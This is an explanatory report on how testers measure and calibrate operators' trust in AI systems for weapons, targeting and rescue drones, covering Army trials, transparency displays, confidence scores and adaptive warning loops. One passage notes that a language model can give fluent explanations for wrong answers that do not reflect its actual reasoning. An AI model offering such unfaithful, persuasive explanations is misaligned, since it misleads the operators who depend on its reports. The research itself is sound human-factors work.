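Electrodes on the fingers can measure skin conductance, which rises when the sweat glands become more active. A tester records the operator's resting level, marks the time of each recommendation and looks for a rise in the next few seconds. An eye tracker can show whether the operator looks at the original video or only at the software's labels.

Measuring sweat and eye movements doesn't interrupt the operator and produces a continuous record, which makes these methods attractive for machines designed to estimate trust as they work. However, sweating is a sign of arousal, which has many causes. A rescuer climbing over rubble sweats from effort, and an air-defence operator may sweat from fear of an incoming missile while fully trusting the radar. Low arousal is ambiguous too, because it can come from confidence in the machine or from boredom. Eye movements are easier to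 interpret, but an operator can look straight at a picture without noticing what is wrong with it.

### Scoring calibration from behaviour

Suppose a machine gives 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. Two operators, Ana and Ben, each follow 80 of the 100.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| **Right recommendations followed** | 76 of 80 (95%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
| **Wrong recommendations rejected** | 16 of 20 (80%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
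| **Total followed** | 80 | 80 |
| **Correct decisions** | 92 | 68 |

A person's reliance on a machine can look perfectly calibrated even when he cannot tell its right recommendations from its wrong ones. For example, Ben uses a machine that is right 80% of the time, and he follows 80% of its right recommendations and 80% of its wrong ones. His overall rate of reliance matches the machine's accuracy, but he would have made more correct decisions, 80 out of 100, by following every recommendation.

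A questionnaire could easily miss whether a person can tell a system's good recommendations from its bad ones. Suppose Ana follows 80% of the system's recommendations. She thinks each one she follows has a 95% chance of being right and each one she rejects has a 20% chance, and she is correct about both. Ben gives every recommendation an 80% chance. Both have an average trust of 80%, which matches the system's accuracy, but Ben lacks what Lee and See call resolution because his trust doesn't vary with how likely each recommendation is to be right.

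Forecasters measure this with the Brier score. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability that a recommendation is right and the outcome, counted as 1 if the recommendation was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better, and Ana scores 0.07 to Ben's 0.16.

When operators have not stated probabilities, testers can subtract the share of wrong advice followed from the share of right advice followed. Ana's result is 95 − 20 = 75 percentage points, and Ben's is 80 − 80 = 0. The same subtraction helps interpret the experiment in which people using one interface followed more right advice but overrode less wrong advice than people using another. The two groups' results are 11.6 and 12.8 points, so they were about equally poor at telling right advice from wrong, and the first group was more ready to follow the AI.

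Besides telling right advice from wrong, an operator has to set the right threshold for acting. Suppose each recommendation is to fire, and firing wrongly is 20 times as bad as wrongly holding fire. Ana's four wrong shots and four missed targets then cause 4 × 20 + 4 = 84 units of harm. Rejecting every recommendation would have caused 80, so even Ana fires too readily. If each recommendation is instead to search a building, and missing a survivor is 100 times as bad as a wasted search, her mistakes cause 4 × 100 + 4 = 404 units of harm. Following every recommendation would have caused only 20.

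Testers should therefore report both shares and the relative harm of the two mistakes. They also need to include enough wrong recommendations to estimate how often people reject them. Ana rejected 16 of 20, but with so few, her long-run rejection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. For a search drone, testers also need to score what the team does when the drone gives no alert, since a team can respond sensibly to every alert and still walk past a survivor the drone missed.

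### What the Army asked its soldiers

In 2023, the Pentagon and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute launched the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE). As of April 2024, no established standards existed for testing and measuring calibrated trust in AI, according to the university's *SEI and DOD Center to Ensure Trustworthiness in AI Systems*.

An Army laboratory at Picatinny Arsenal, New Jersey, took on CaTE's work on AI-enabled weapons. In *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025) describe how they gathered data at six events. One version of the abstract gives the number of soldiers as over 80, but the full paper lists 114.

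| Event | Soldiers | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| **Tabletop exercise** | 13 | Planned attacks without robots, then with the armed drones and four-legged robots projected for 2030 and 2040 |
| **Drone demonstration** | 10 | Handled four drone systems, watched live fire and heard explanations of failures |
| **Virtual environment** | 26 | Used a simulated armed drone and four-legged robot |
| **Force-on-force exercises** | 18 | Operated new systems in mock battles over three weeks, by day and night |
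| **Engineering event** | 23 | Used a four-legged robot and AI mission-planning software in platoon exercises |
| **Live fire** | 24 | Dropped training rounds from drones (18) or trained with an armed four-legged robot (6) |

Mezzacappa and colleagues thought that general questionnaires such as the Jian scale missed what is distinctive about trusting a weapon in battle. With advice from experienced soldiers at West Point, they wrote a survey that compares the AI with a "battle buddy", a fellow soldier. Its questions cover behavior such as staying concealed, giving covering fire, not shooting friendly troops and carrying out an order to kill without close supervision. Soldiers rated some items from 1 to 5, marked others true or false, and explained their answers.

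Asking soldiers to compare a robot with a battle buddy makes the questions more relevant, but it also changes what they measure. A soldier may rate the robot below a battle buddy and still trust it the right amount. The rating also depends on the buddy, so the same robot could score higher in a weak squad than in a strong one.

The researchers then tested the survey with factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of questions that people tend to answer alike. If the survey measured trust clearly, the questions about trust should have grouped together in a way that made sense. The analysis produced four groups. One concerned how well the device worked and followed the mission plan, another how negligent or dangerous it was, and a third how it compared with a soldier. The fourth contained positive questions about trust, but they ran in the opposite direction from what the researchers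 expected. Mezzacappa and colleagues concluded that this version of the survey may not be a clear measure of trust, perhaps because some questions were confusing or asked about two things at once.

That conclusion is tentative because the analysis used data from 67 soldiers across three events, and factor analysis can give unstable results with so few people. But it is a good reason not to treat a score from this survey as a measure of trust until the Army has revised the survey.

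The live-fire event could have tested calibration more directly. The researchers divided the drone users into three groups whose drones had different levels of success, so well-calibrated trust should have been highest where the drone did best. But the paper gives no trust scores from this or any other event, and the researchers were still analysing their data. The event ended when all three drones had broken. The armed robot also malfunctioned, and only four of its six users aligned its sights and completed a round of practice.

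### Good shooting and low trust

An earlier Army trial did produce trust scores. *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* (Brewer, Baker and colleagues, 2022) covers 12 soldiers studied at Fort Carson, Colorado, in 2020. Eight were operators and gunners who controlled armed robotic vehicles from inside a crewed armoured vehicle. The other four ran the crewed vehicles.

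Four robotic-vehicle crews each completed seven scored engagements in live-fire gunnery. The crews gave the technology low ratings, even though they reached the qualifying score of 70 points in 23 of the 28 engagements. A novice crew accounted for four of the five failures.

| Average rating | Operators | Gunners |
|---|---|---|
| **Trust in the cameras and related systems (0 to 100)** | 25.9 | 50.6 |
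| **Trustworthiness of the robotic vehicle (1 to 7)** | 1.6 | 3.5 |
| **Autonomous capability of the robotic vehicle (1 to 7)** | 1.4 | 2.0 |

The gunnery scores can't establish that the soldiers under-trusted the vehicles, even though they shot well and had low trust. The soldiers chose to do many tasks by hand, so the scores partly reflect their own skill. The vehicles were also early in development. They had technical faults, and safety limits kept them slow in autonomous mode, so soldiers who avoided that mode may have judged it correctly. To find out, testers would have had to run the same course with the autonomous functions on and compare the results.

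The ratings also may not reflect each soldier's own experience. Gunners criticised the vehicle's self-driving although they did not use it, and Brewer and colleagues suggest that the operators may have influenced the gunners' views. If so, questionnaires from 12 crew members do not provide 12 independent opinions of the machine.

Brewer and colleagues also tried a measure that did not interrupt the crews. They transcribed what crews said during four gunnery runs and used software to count words by category. Words about perception, such as "look" and "saw", made up about 6 to 8% of the talk in most runs and about 4% in the run with the lowest score, compared with 2.7% in ordinary language. With only four runs, the difference could be chance. Even if the pattern holds up, it may reflect how well a crew searches for targets rather than how much it trusts the vehicle.

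Rescue services could run a similar trial in a training ruin, where testers can know in advance what is in every space, and record which drone reports a team believes.

### What the guidebooks ask of testers

CaTE's guidebook on lethal autonomous weapons, by Mellinger, Brooks, Fairfax and Justice, appeared on 11 April 2025. It recommends how to develop, test and evaluate weapons that use machine learning, and emphasises both the system's trustworthiness and the operator's trust (*CaTE guidebook publication details and scope*, 2026). CaTE defines calibrated trust as a process that aims at an ideal state, in which a person places "an appropriate amount of trust" in the machine given its strengths and weaknesses (*CaTE Guidebook provides recommendations on discussing, designing, and integrating trust*, 2026). A tester using this definition has to establish those strengths and weaknesses and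 decide how much trust is appropriate before judging anyone's trust.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025) is more specific about procedure and calls for a more thorough evaluation than surveys of users' opinions. Testers should find out under what conditions the system works, where it fails and where its performance is uncertain. They should also measure whether operators understand the situation, can predict what will happen next, and know who is responsible for what. The guidebook suggests measures such as accuracy, response time and how well the team carries out the commander's intent.

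Tests should depend on how much control a person has over the system. If an operator must approve each action, testers should check that the display explains the recommendation well enough for an informed decision. If the operator only supervises, testers should check whether the system detects anomalies and alerts the operator, and whether the operator responds effectively. If nobody supervises, they should check that the system stays within the commander's intent without help. Since one machine may switch between these modes during a mission, testers should also examine the handovers, including cases where the system depends on a person to step in and nobody does. That last test would have been relevant to Patriot, whose developers assumed that operators would compensate for its errors.

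The guidebook is advisory and sets no pass mark for calibration. In it, the Department of Defense states that measures of how people and autonomous machines work together are not yet mature. The guidebook also excludes decision aids that do not physically act, which seems to leave out targeting software such as Maven. The department's separate *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers AI applications more broadly.

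The lack of a pass mark has an advantage, because a required trust score would give manufacturers a reason to make machines seem trustworthy. Razin and Alexander note that vendors generally benefit from as much trust as possible, whereas testers should want trust to match performance. They also argue that testers cannot assess trust just once, or separately from the people who will use the system, because both the machine's performance and what users need from it vary with the situation. Trust scores from engineers at a test range are therefore a poor guide to how much a newly trained platoon will trust the system.

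### Why trials differ from operations

Danger is the hardest condition to reproduce. Shaw notes that researchers struggle to give laboratory participants anything real to lose. Economists use money as the stake, but the evacuation simulations suggested that small bonuses are a poor substitute for danger. Live fire adds some real risk, but in the Army's drone event the targets stood still and no enemy fired back.

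Fatigue is easier to include, because testers can measure the same operators when rested and again at the end of a night shift. The Pentagon's guidebook recommends allowing for stress, workload and fatigue. It also warns that the methods assume people will respond predictably, which may not hold under stress. If tired operators reject far less of the wrong advice they receive, averaging their rested and tired results could hide the drop.

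It is also hard to measure how well operators catch errors when the machine rarely makes them. If a machine is right 99% of the time, testers need about 2,000 recommendations to observe 20 errors, which takes more than 33 hours at one a minute. Even an operator who catches all 20 could miss up to about 14% of errors in the long run, by the reasoning behind the rule of three. Testers can plant extra errors, but frequent failures would probably make operators check the machine more carefully than usual. Testers could instead give many operators a long run of correct recommendations followed by a single wrong one. That would show what share of operators catch the first failure, but not how reliably any one operator does so.

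A trial may also produce the wrong kind of failure. Soldiers whose drone breaks learn that it is fragile, but not how often it would mistake a friendly vehicle for an enemy. According to Razin and Alexander, Patriot's testing before the 2003 war included a few interception tests against aircraft, tens of passes by real aircraft and hundreds of simulated flight paths. Many of the friendly flights during the war had features that those tests had not covered. Measuring the crews' trust during the tests could not have shown how they would react to a type of false track they had never seen.

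Soldiers in trials also know they are being watched. For the CaTE work, researchers lived alongside soldiers for a month and attached audio recorders to their uniforms or packs and cameras to the operators. Soldiers might check the machine more often than usual to look careful, or use it more than they would like because the developers are waiting for feedback. They may behave more naturally later in the month, once they have had time to get used to the cameras. Equipment logs from ordinary duty would be less intrusive, but they record only what the operator did, so someone would have to establish afterwards which of the machine's recommendations had been right.

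## Does it help to show operators what the machine knows?

If a machine's display looks the same whether its recommendation is right or wrong, the operator has to find other evidence or treat every recommendation alike. Researchers use "transparency" to mean the information a system gives about its aims, reasons, confidence and limits. In several experiments, transparency helped people reject wrong advice, but in others it made them more willing to accept it. The effect seems to depend largely on whether people could check the information against something else.

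### Three levels of information

Military researchers often design such displays around the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency model, which Jessie Chen and colleagues published through the US Army Research Laboratory in 2014. In this model, an agent is any software or robot that pursues a goal with some independence. The table lists the model's three levels, as described in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), and illustrates them with an invented example of a drone searching a smoke-filled warehouse.

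| Level | What the display shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | The agent's current state, goal and plan | Searching the upper floor, east side first |
| **2** | Its reasons and the constraints it considered | A caller heard voices on the east side, and the battery will last for one floor |
| **3** | What it expects to happen, and how uncertain that is | Six minutes to finish, but smoke may hide people in two rooms |

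Knowing the machine's reasons lets an operator correct it as well as judge it. If the team leader knows that rescuers have already brought out the people the caller heard, the leader can send the drone west instead.

The levels correspond to three stages in an older theory of how people understand a situation: noticing what is there, grasping what it means and predicting what comes next. Each stage builds on the one before, but a designer can leave a level out of the display. Chen and colleagues suggested that an operator with little time may need only the plan and its expected result. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for the Australian defence department, noted that nobody had tested this.

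### Tests with several unmanned vehicles

*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) tested the model on college students who directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles in a simulated base defence. For each mission, the software recommended Plan A and offered Plan B as the alternative. Students had to weigh the vehicles' speed, coverage and capabilities against the commander's aims, which they learned from short intelligence messages. The simplest display gave only the plan. A second version added the software's reasons, and a third also listed uncertainties, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed.

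The table gives the results Bhaskara reports. Its last column is the measure of discrimination used for Ana and Ben, the share of right advice followed minus the share of wrong advice followed.

| Display | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Plan only** | 76% | 55% | 31 points |
| **Plan and reasons** | 87% | 67% | 54 points |
| **Plan, reasons and uncertainties** | 89% | 81% | 70 points |

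Showing students the reasons helped them accept right advice and reject wrong advice. Showing them the uncertainties made little difference to how often they accepted right advice, but helped them reject considerably more wrong advice. Neither response time nor workload changed detectably.

These are impressive gains, but the supporting information on the students' display was always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong. The experiment therefore shows how well people can use a true account of a plan's weaknesses. Operators in the field may not have such an account, because a dirty lens that causes a drone's wrong recommendation can also make its explanation wrong.

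Later tests only partly supported the original finding. When Stowers and colleagues repeated the experiment with a slightly different interface, students again performed best with the fullest display, but they took significantly longer to decide. In another study, people monitored a simulated robot that carried supplies for an infantry squad. They understood and anticipated its behaviour better when the display included the robot's predictions, but adding its uncertainties did not help further.

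Adding a detail to a good explanation can remove most of its benefit. In an experiment by Wright and colleagues, participants guided a convoy with help from software called RoboLeader, which sometimes recommended a change of route. Those who saw a reason, such as dense fog ahead, accepted fewer wrong recommendations than those who saw none. This benefit largely disappeared when the message also gave the age of the fog report. An hour-old report is hard to interpret because the fog may have cleared or thickened since.

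The participants who saw only the reason made the fewest of these mistakes but also reported the least trust in RoboLeader. A designer who chose among the three displays by reported trust would have rejected the one with the fewest mistakes.

### A robot with a faulty camera

*The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016) tested explanations that a robot generated automatically. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision problem, is a mathematical model for choosing actions when some facts are hidden. The robot used its sensor readings to estimate the probability of danger in a building, then chose the assessment with the best expected result for its partner's safety and time. It made the explanations by inserting its readings or probabilities into prepared sentences. For example, if it calculated a 67% probability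 that a building was safe, it reported being 67% confident.

The experiment was an online game with 202 people. In each of three missions, a participant searched eight buildings after a robot had scanned them and declared each one safe or dangerous. Protective gear took about 30 seconds to put on and another 30 to take off. Anyone who entered a dangerous building without the gear died in the game and had to restart the mission. Some participants had a robot that was always right, while others had one with a faulty camera that sometimes missed gunmen, so it sometimes declared a dangerous building safe. The table shows the results for the faulty robot.

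| What the robot reported | Correct decisions about gear | Missions completed | Trust in its ability (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assessment only** | 71.9% | 52.2% | 4.31 |
| **Also chemical sensor and camera readings** | 74.0% | 43.0% | 4.28 |
| **Also chemical sensor, camera and microphone readings** | 87.0% | 93.7% | 6.07 |
| **Also a confidence score** | 91.9% | 97.0% | 6.15 |

Readings from two sensors didn't help, because when participants learned that the camera had detected no gunmen, they could not tell whether there were none or the camera had missed them. The microphone provided a separate check. If it picked up a hostile conversation in a building where the camera detected nobody, participants had a reason to put on the gear.

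The confidence score worked because the robot had already made that comparison. Suppose a building is equally likely to be safe or dangerous at first, a clear camera picture is five times as likely in a safe building, and a friendly conversation is three times as likely in a safe one. Observing both makes the odds of safety 15 to 1, or 94%. If a hostile conversation is three times as likely in a dangerous building, hearing one instead lowers the odds to 5 to 3, or 63%. The robot might still declare the building safe, but its partner would see from the lower score that the judgment was less certain.

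The people in the last two groups trusted a robot with a broken camera almost as much as others trusted the perfect one. This may reflect how useful the robot's reports were rather than over-trust, because these people made far more correct decisions than those who heard only the assessment.

People who saw the confidence score also rated their understanding of how the robot made decisions higher, at 5.51 out of 7, against 3.66 for those who heard only the assessment. Wang and colleagues found this worrying, because a percentage doesn't explain how the robot works. People could not have learned from it, for example, that the camera needed repair.

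The size of the benefit is less certain than the table suggests. After the two-sensor version failed, the researchers added the two successful explanations in a second round and assigned 25 people to use the faulty robot with each. According to a companion paper, *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016), the analysis includes only 37 of those 50 people. If people tended to give up after dying repeatedly, the completion rates are too high. But even if the missing 13 would have failed every mission, the two groups together would have completed about 71% of their missions, well above the 52% for people who heard only the assessment.

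Explanations made no significant difference with the robot that was always right. This is unsurprising, since participants learned after entering each building whether the robot had been right, and they had no errors to look for.

### When a confidence score misleads

A confidence score helps only if it falls when the machine becomes less accurate. Suppose software labels vehicles in drone footage as military or civilian, and in tests the labels marked "90% confident" are right 90% of the time. The enemy then starts using camouflage patterns the software has never seen. The software still marks its labels "90% confident", but those labels are now right only 60% of the time.

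An analyst working from radio reports, which camouflage does not affect, is right 75% of the time. When the software disagrees, the analyst can use the earlier formula for the robot that guessed to decide what to do, if the analyst's errors are unrelated to the software's.

| | Software right 90% of the time | Software right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| **Score on the display** | 90% | 90% |
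| **How often analyst and software disagree** | 30% | 45% |
| **Chance that the software is right when they disagree** | 75% | 33% |

When the analyst and the software disagreed in the tests, the analyst should have sided with the software. That is no longer true under camouflage, but the display does not show the change. An analyst who keeps deferring to the software will be wrong in two out of three disagreements, and disagreements will be more frequent. Smoke could cause the same problem with a search drone.

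Testers can miss this fault if they combine the results from all conditions. If four-fifths of the test pictures are clear and one-fifth show camouflage, the software is right 84% of the time overall, and its score of 90% looks only slightly too high. They need to compare the score with the software's accuracy in smoke, darkness, rubble and camouflage separately, and even then the enemy may try something no test included.

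Marusich and colleagues propose showing operators both how much uncertainty there is and where it comes from. The software may have learned from too few examples, or the incoming data may be incomplete, inconsistent or corrupt. A search leader who is told that smoke covers half the picture can send the drone to another window, but a score of 70% doesn't show what to do. Marusich and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still lack reliable, unbiased measures of AI uncertainty.

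People may not benefit from confidence information even when they use it. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 students each chose between two vehicles for 200 missions, with advice from software that was right 75% of the time. About half the students saw whether the software was "somewhat" or "highly" confident. This made no overall difference to how accurately they used the advice. When the software was less confident, they rejected more wrong advice but also more right advice. In an earlier experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, pilots who saw how confident an aid was in its advice about ice on the aircraft were less prone to automation bias, but many rejected all low-confidence advice, even when it was correct.

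The reconnaissance robot's score may have been more useful because it fell when the sensors conflicted, which was often when the robot was wrong. Its partners also had no other information to rely on, whereas the students could compare the vehicles themselves. A fuller explanation of how the software had reached its advice, including how rain and other conditions affected each vehicle, did make the same students faster and more accurate, and they reported less workload.

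### Explanations that make wrong advice more convincing

An explanation can make people more willing to accept advice without helping them tell good advice from bad. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 experiments with 19,774 participants in healthcare and other fields. They concluded that explanations may make a system more acceptable to users but often don't improve their decisions. Explanations that were too technical, too demanding or too simple could reinforce misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who knew little about AI.

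The review is better evidence that this happens than of how often. Romeo and Conti searched for studies of automation bias and over-reliance, and excluded studies of trust calibration that did not address automation bias, so they may have left out experiments in which explanations worked well.

Some experiments with unmanned vehicles, much like Mercado's, found the same problem. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* cites two in which fuller displays helped people distinguish right advice from wrong, mainly by getting them to accept more of the right advice, but also biased them towards agreeing. In a third, by Bhaskara and colleagues in 2021, people with a fuller display rejected less of the wrong advice and became worse at telling the two apart. In another study, people with fuller displays still accepted wrong advice from a highly reliable system, perhaps because they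 did not examine the extra information closely.

Explanations can raise analysts' overall accuracy even as they lead analysts to accept more wrong recommendations. Suppose software recommends 200 strikes, of which 150 are right and 50 are wrong. Without explanations, analysts accept 80% of the right recommendations and 40% of the wrong ones. With explanations, they accept 90% and 50%. The share of correct decisions rises from 75% to 80%, but the number of wrong strikes accepted also rises, from 20 to 25.

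| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| **Right strikes rejected** | 30 | 15 |
| **Wrong strikes accepted** | 20 | 25 |
| **Correct decisions** | 75% | 80% |
| **Harm, if a wrong strike is 20 times as bad as a missed one** | 430 | 515 |

The analysts are no better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones, since the acceptance rates for the two differ by 40 points with or without explanations. Their accuracy improves only because most recommendations are right, and the explanations increase the total harm. If the recommendations were to search buildings, and missing a survivor were 100 times as bad as a wasted search, the same change in acceptance rates would nearly halve the harm, from 3,020 to 1,525. An explanation that only makes people more likely to accept recommendations could therefore help a rescue service, even though it could be dangerous for a targeting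 team.

Persuasion is a greater concern when the advice comes from a language model, because the model can write an equally fluent explanation for a right answer and a wrong one. The explanation also may not describe how the model reached its answer. The reconnaissance robot's sentences were stiff, but they reported the readings and probabilities it had used to decide.

### Evidence that the operator can check

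A convincing explanation may give the operator nothing to check. Suppose the drone in the warehouse reports that the upper floor is empty because it found "no heat pattern consistent with a human body". That would be equally true if smoke had blocked the camera. A better display would show the heat images, the time of each pass and a floor plan marking the two rooms the drone could not see into. The leader could then send someone to those rooms, or listen at the walls, without deciding how far to trust the drone in general.

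The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile. If the display had also explained that the object's speed and descent matched such a missile, it would have been accurate, but it would probably have made the crew more confident in the wrong answer, because a returning aircraft also met the criteria. The crew needed evidence that could distinguish a missile from an aircraft. The display could have shown that the track was also consistent with the published return route. It could also have warned that the battery lacked the codes for the simpler identification mode, so the lack of a reply was weaker evidence of an enemy.

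Showing operators the original picture gives them some way to check the machine's label. *Teammates Instead of Tools* (Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulation in which four drones photographed soldiers and people had to classify each soldier as friendly, enemy or neutral. In one version, the screen added a message such as "Maverick thinks this is a FRIENDLY", without giving a reason. People could compare that label with the photograph. But the person and the machine might both misread the same photograph, so the known positions of friendly units would be a stronger check.

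The kind of detail a system adds therefore matters. In *Black Box Warfare*, Israeli personnel were more reluctant to approve strikes when the intelligence came from AI, and more detailed information removed this difference. That would be an improvement only if the details helped them recognise bad targets.

### Designs that make people check

Some researchers reply that explanations are less of a problem than letting people read them passively. Marusich and colleagues describe three designs, which psychologists call cognitive forcing functions, that interrupt quick acceptance of a system's advice. The system can require the operator to decide before seeing its advice, delay the advice, or show it only on request. Buçinca and colleagues found that such designs led to better decisions and more appropriate reliance on AI, although people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more. In a visual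 search task, Kunar and colleagues found that people missed fewer targets when the computer's suggestions appeared only after they had searched the image themselves. Analysts looking for survivors in drone footage have a similar task.

Telling people to be careful seems to help less. In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, another experiment with unmanned vehicles, some participants got a message whenever their trust was inappropriate, telling them to take their time and check the display carefully. The message did not help them use the advice more accurately, but a more transparent display did. Deciding before seeing the machine's advice does not guarantee appropriate reliance either, since people in the simulated drone strike did so and still deferred to a robot whose advice was guesswork.

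Checking also takes time, though the amount varies. Mercado's fuller displays did not slow students down. In a target-classification experiment by Helldin and colleagues, information about sensor accuracy and uncertainty helped people classify targets better but slowed them down and increased their workload. The time added by a forced delay is more predictable. If a search team has 300 drone pictures to examine and the software hides its markings for ten seconds on each, the delay adds 50 minutes for one analyst, or ten minutes for five analysts who share the work. That may be worthwhile if the analysts find a survivor the software missed, but not if they could have spent the time directing rescuers to several people it had already found.

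Commanders usually have time for extra checks before striking fixed sites. Spending five more minutes on each of 1,000 targets would take about 83 hours, which ten or eleven people could cover in one eight-hour shift. The crew that fired on the Tornado had only about a minute to decide. With so little time, a crew cannot request more information or work through a list of reasons, so any evidence against the system's classification has to appear beside the track as soon as the system has it.

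## Can the machine detect and correct misplaced trust?

A display that shows a machine's weaknesses helps only operators who look at it and act on it. Some researchers therefore want the system to monitor operators as well, and to step in when they seem to trust it too much or too little. In simulated drone flights, a one-line warning got many people to stop relying on software that had become unreliable. But the warning system depended on the researchers' input about when the software was unreliable, and in a disaster or a battle nobody may be able to provide that.

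### The control loop

The basic design is a feedback loop. The system estimates the operator's trust, usually from behaviour, because operators don't have time for questionnaires during a mission. It also estimates how reliable the machine is under the current conditions. If trust is well above reliability, the system can warn the operator or give the machine less autonomy. If trust is well below reliability, the system can explain the machine's recommendation or show the machine's past performance. Then it makes both estimates again.

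Suppose a team leader's choices suggest that she expects a search drone to be right 85% of the time, while tests suggest that it is right 60% of the time in smoke. The estimated gap is 25 points of over-trust. If each estimate could be off by 15 points, the actual gap could range from 55 points of over-trust to 5 points of under-trust, and a warning to rely on the drone less could push her the wrong way.

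Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built such a loop into a chatbot for hiring, financial and legal questions and recorded 144 steps over 15 sessions. They designed it to respond to over-trust with explanations, a method borrowed from research on restoring trust after a failure. The gap narrowed in all six cases where someone corrected the chatbot's answer instead. They also set stricter thresholds for riskier tasks, but these did not make the loop intervene more readily.

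### How trust rises and falls

A loop that cannot keep asking operators how much they trust the machine has to predict it. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, described trust with a Beta distribution, a standard curve for an uncertain quantity between 0 and 1. Its two parameters, a and b, act as running totals of good and bad experience, and its average gives the predicted trust:

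trust = a / (a + b)

Each success adds a fixed amount to a, and each failure adds a fixed amount to b. The amounts differ between people, but for most people in Guo and Yang's data, a failure added more to b than a success added to a. Suppose an operator starts with a = 4 and b = 1, a success adds 1, and a failure adds 3.

| | a | b | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | 4 | 1 | 0.80 |
| **After one failure** | 4 | 4 | 0.50 |
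| **After 4 more successes** | 8 | 4 | 0.67 |
| **After 12 successes in all** | 16 | 4 | 0.80 |

One failure takes 12 successes to undo. A more experienced operator would lose less trust after the same failure. Someone with a = 40 and b = 10 also starts at 0.80 but falls only to 0.75.

Over many tasks, trust in a machine with constant reliability r settles at

r × s / (r × s + (1 − r) × f)

where s is what a success adds and f is what a failure adds. With s = 1 and f = 3, trust in a machine that is right 90% of the time settles at 0.75, which is too low if trust is meant to be an estimate of reliability. But the formula assumes that the operator sees every failure. If the operator notices only one failure in ten and counts the rest as successes, trust settles at 0.97, which is too high. A search team that rarely learns about missed survivors could end up in that position.

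Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people who had each supervised four simulated drones and reported their trust after each of 100 trials. To predict one person's trust, they used data from the other 38, that person's first ten reports, and every tenth report after that. The typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two older models. The researchers had removed data on operators' behaviour from the older models so that all three used the same information, which may have put the older models at a disadvantage. The new model's error rose to 0.085 when it was given a report only every 25 trials, so it reduces the need to ask people about their trust but doesn't eliminate it.

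Guo and Yang's model also failed for some people. They found "oscillators", whose trust swung more than the model predicted, and "disbelievers", whose trust stayed very low whatever the drones did. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) again found three types in a larger sample and tried to predict a person's type in advance. The model also assumes that the machine's ability stays constant and that its result is known at once, which is often untrue in a disaster or a war.

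### Warning people about their choices

Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, inferred trust from people's choices instead of measuring it directly. They reasoned that someone who hands a task to a machine must expect it to do the task better than they would. That person over-trusts the machine if they are in fact better at the task, while someone who does the task by hand under-trusts the machine if it is better.

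They tested the part of this method that deals with over-trust in an online drone simulator. Participants flew to a series of checkpoints and looked for potholes in pictures of the road. At each one, they could inspect the picture themselves or leave it to the drone's software. The software was right 90% of the time for the first six checkpoints. Then a thunderstorm began, and its accuracy fell to 50%. An indicator on the screen showed the drop. The researchers had told participants that people got about 75% of inspections right.

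During the storm, the system counted every choice of the software as a sign of over-trust. It gave a cue when someone chose the software and had also done so at at least one of the previous two checkpoints. The cue was a red warning triangle, a falling tone, a cartoon drone with expressive eyes, or the message "This choice might not be a good idea," depending on the group. A fifth group got no cue. The table covers the six storm checkpoints at which cues could appear.

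| Cue | Inspected by hand, good weather | Inspected by hand, storm | Correct results, storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| **Warning triangle** | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| **Falling tone** | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| **Written message** | 17% | 63% | 72% |
| **Cartoon drone** | 20% | 37% | 62% |

The group without a cue barely changed its behaviour, although the sky had darkened and the indicator had dropped. Only the written message clearly increased manual inspection compared with no cue. It also helped people tell damaged road from sound road, but overall accuracy did not differ statistically significantly between the groups. People who inspected pictures by hand in the storm were right about 86% of the time. If everyone could have matched that, the message achieved a little under half of the possible gain.

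The results cover only 116 of the 194 people who started, because the other 78 flew too far off the route to finish in time. Some people may also have chosen the software because it was faster, and others because they underestimated their own skill, which a warning about the drone would not correct.

Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment*, then tested both kinds of misplaced trust on 70 people, using the written message. They first had 32 other people inspect the pictures by hand to check that humans were worse than the software in good weather (83% against 88%) and better in a storm (79% against 50%). The table shows how often participants inspected by hand.

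| Weather | Cue | First 8 checkpoints | Next 8 | Last 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Good, storm, good** | No | 23% | 28% | 26% |
| **Good, storm, good** | Yes | 19% | 50% | 22% |
| **Storm, good, storm** | No | 46% | 32% | 63% |
| **Storm, good, storm** | Yes | 45% | 22% | 71% |

The message again had its largest effect when a storm followed good weather. By the second storm, people who did not get the message had learned to do most inspections by hand. The evidence on under-trust is weaker. Both groups that started in a storm inspected by hand less when the weather cleared, and the researchers tested the change within each group instead of comparing the groups directly.

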